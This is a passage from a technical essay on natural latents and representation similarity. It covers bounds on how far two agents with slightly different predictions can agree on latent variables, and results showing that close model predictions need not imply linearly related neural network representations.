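Another reply is to choose the latents more carefully. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, each agent resamples each observable given the others and uses the resampled values as the latent. This latent is nearly always two copies of the record for the optimist and two unrelated strings of noise for the pessimist.

These latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now roughly agree on what each value implies about the records. If the two redrawn strings match, both agents conclude that the records equal them. If they don't match, the pessimist concludes nothing about the records, while the optimist suspects a single fault in either the channel or one of the redraws. The optimist would have to assume two more faults, each with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, to reach the pessimist's view, so the agents' conclusions differ by about 100 bits.

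Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound in July 2024. With n observables, the KL divergence between the agents' joint distributions of observables and latent is the sum of D(P‖Q) and one term for each redrawn observable, each no larger than D(P‖Q). The divergence between their conclusions about the observables, given the latent, can't exceed this sum, so it is at most (n + 1)D(P‖Q). For the channel, the bound is 150 bits. For 2,000 coin flips treated separately, it is 2,001 times D(P‖Q). Wentworth and Lorell thought a better proof could greatly reduce this factor, and suggested using only a few observables at a time until then. Even a perfect bound of this kind would ensure only that the agents interpret a given value of the latent in similar ways, not that one agent could compute the other's latent.

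### One reference, or every mixture

The agents could also test their latents against a single distribution, such as the true distribution of the environment. The mediator theorem would then apply unchanged. If the channel works, the pessimist's constant has a mediation error of a million bits and fails the test. But no agent can observe the whole true distribution, and the pessimist can't run this test until it has seen some records.

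*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) instead requires latents to stay natural as the weights of a mixture change. If a latent's errors are at most ε for all weights, they are at most ε for each component, since that component can be given all the weight. The optimist's X1 fails this requirement because its redundancy error under Q0 is a million bits, and the constant fails it under P0. B meets it with a tolerance of one bit, because the uncertainty about whether the channel works never exceeds one bit.

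Even a single mixture limits the redundancy error under each of its components. The error under the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors under the components, so if the mixture's error is at most ε, the error under a component with weight α is at most ε/α. If ε is a billionth of a bit and α is 2⁻⁵⁰, this limit is about a million bits, which is X1's actual error under Q0.

For mediation, the error has to stay small over the whole range of weights. The post argues that it is enough for the error to have zero gradient with respect to the weights, but zero gradient at a single setting is not enough. Suppose two sensors always agree under one distribution and always disagree under another, and each reads high half the time under both. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, the readings are independent, so a constant mediates exactly. The error is at its minimum there,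 so its gradient is also zero. But under either distribution alone, the constant leaves one bit unexplained.

### Should a small update change one's concepts?

Some readers of the 2024 counterexample doubted that this sensitivity is a defect. One imagined two competing theories of how to predict neural activity, and a new paper whose experiment decides between them. Researchers who only skim the abstract receive very few bits, yet they may rightly change the concepts they use to describe the brain. On this view, the size of an update has no fixed relation to the size of the system it concerns. Another reader compared such changes to phase transitions and hoped only that they would be rare.

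The objection is right that a pessimist who sees one pair of matching million-bit records should become practically certain that the channel works, and should then treat the record as something the two ends share. But this justifies one agent changing its view after seeing new evidence. It doesn't help two agents translate between their latents while they still have different evidence.

A more constructive suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep one latent for a working channel and another for a broken one, with a probability for each, rather than derive a single latent from the whole mixture. The optimist and the pessimist would then have the same two latents and disagree only about the probabilities. B does much the same with a single variable. Readers also questioned whether people's experiences and language models' training data differ in the way that P and Q do. The counterexample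 doesn't address that question.

### Agreement on data instead of predictions

In September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell still assumed that both agents make identical predictions, and acknowledged that their theorems are not robust when the agreement is only approximate. They expected the problem to arise when agents who initially agree update on new information. They suggested a version of the theory based on program lengths as one way to avoid it.

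*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* considers two agents that see the same strings of data and each look for a latent string that helps compress them. For mediation, the latent and a separate remainder for each string must together be nearly the shortest description of all the data. For redundancy, the latent and any one string's remainder must be nearly the shortest description of that string. If two latents meet both conditions to within ε and ε′ bits, a program of length O(ε + ε′ + log K) converts either into the other, where K is the complexity of the data.

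Given two matching records, the optimist and the pessimist must both put the record into the latent, whatever they expected beforehand. This holds only if they see the same data and use the same programming language and background knowledge. One reviewer noted that the post gives no rigorous example of such a latent.

Mixtures like P and Q are also hard to handle within a single distribution. In July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* named them as the remaining hard case for converting stochastic natural latents into deterministic ones. Lorell's August 2026 proof covers them, but only for one distribution at a time, so it doesn't apply to agents whose predictions differ.

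### The same failure in neural networks

A similar problem arises with learned representations. Many classifiers and language models turn each input x into a vector f(x) and each label or next word y into a vector g(y), and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). A small KL divergence between the predictions of two such models does not guarantee that their representations are nearly linearly related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing pairs of models.

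In one construction, all label vectors have the same length ρ, and each input vector is closest in angle to the vector of its correct label. To get the second model, the label vectors are permuted and each input vector is moved so that it keeps its length and its angle to the correct label's vector. As ρ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the correct label, so the KL divergence between their predictions tends to zero. But the input vectors don't change with ρ, and for a suitable permutation no linear map takes one model's input vectors to the other's. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

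These models differ in how they rank the wrong labels. Given a photograph of a truck, one may rank "ship" above "horse" and the other the reverse. Both models give these labels probabilities close to zero, so the difference hardly affects the KL divergence. But the vectors depend on log-probabilities, which can still differ greatly.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a distance based on log-probabilities. For each label, they divide each model's log-probabilities by a measure of how much they vary between inputs, then calculate how much the difference between the models' scaled values varies. They do the same with inputs and labels exchanged, and take the largest result. Small extra terms make this a metric, so the distance between the first and last models in a chain is at most the sum of the distances along it. If the distance between two models is at most ε and their representations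 have M dimensions, the representations' dissimilarity is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25 for two dimensions, or below 0.0005 for a thousand. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished.

They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This shows that training can produce such permutations. It doesn't show that this happens when predictions are close, because the KL divergence between the models was above 1.1. On synthetic data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar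 representations.

In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues used a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) before conversion to probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, but a small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if every probability is at least some τ > 0. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Using Jensen–Shannon divergence instead would not solve the problem, because the bound would depend on τ in nearly the same way.

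The choice of distance between predictions matters when one network learns to imitate another. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise a bird's species and attributes such as the colour of its crest. Student networks that minimised KL divergence to the teacher's species predictions matched its accuracy on species, but linear classifiers predicted the attributes from these students' representations only slightly better than chance. When students instead minimised the absolute differences in logits, the classifiers' accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

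### Identical outputs with a tolerance inside

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) includes a tolerance in its definition of a unique representation. A model's representation is ε-nearly identifiable up to a group of maps, such as rigid motions, if for any two optimal training runs some map in the group brings the representations within ε of each other on essentially every input. This bound applies to every pair of optimal runs, so error can't build up past ε along a chain of them, just as with natural latents under a shared distribution.

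They prove that the internal layers of many networks have this property up to rigid motions, provided all optimal runs compute the same outputs and the later layers roughly preserve distances, changing small ones by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two representations that lead to the same outputs then have nearly the same internal distances, so a rigid motion nearly aligns them. The tolerance is proportional to √(2L + L²), so reducing L a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, makes the tolerance only about ten times smaller.

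The theorem's tolerance applies only to the representations. The outputs must be identical, so the theorem doesn't cover agents whose predictions differ slightly. Measurements on trained models include the effects of differences in both representations and outputs. For two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found an average error of 13% of the representation's diameter after the best linear map, and 15% after the best rigid motion with rescaling. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the errors were 17.5% and 21%.
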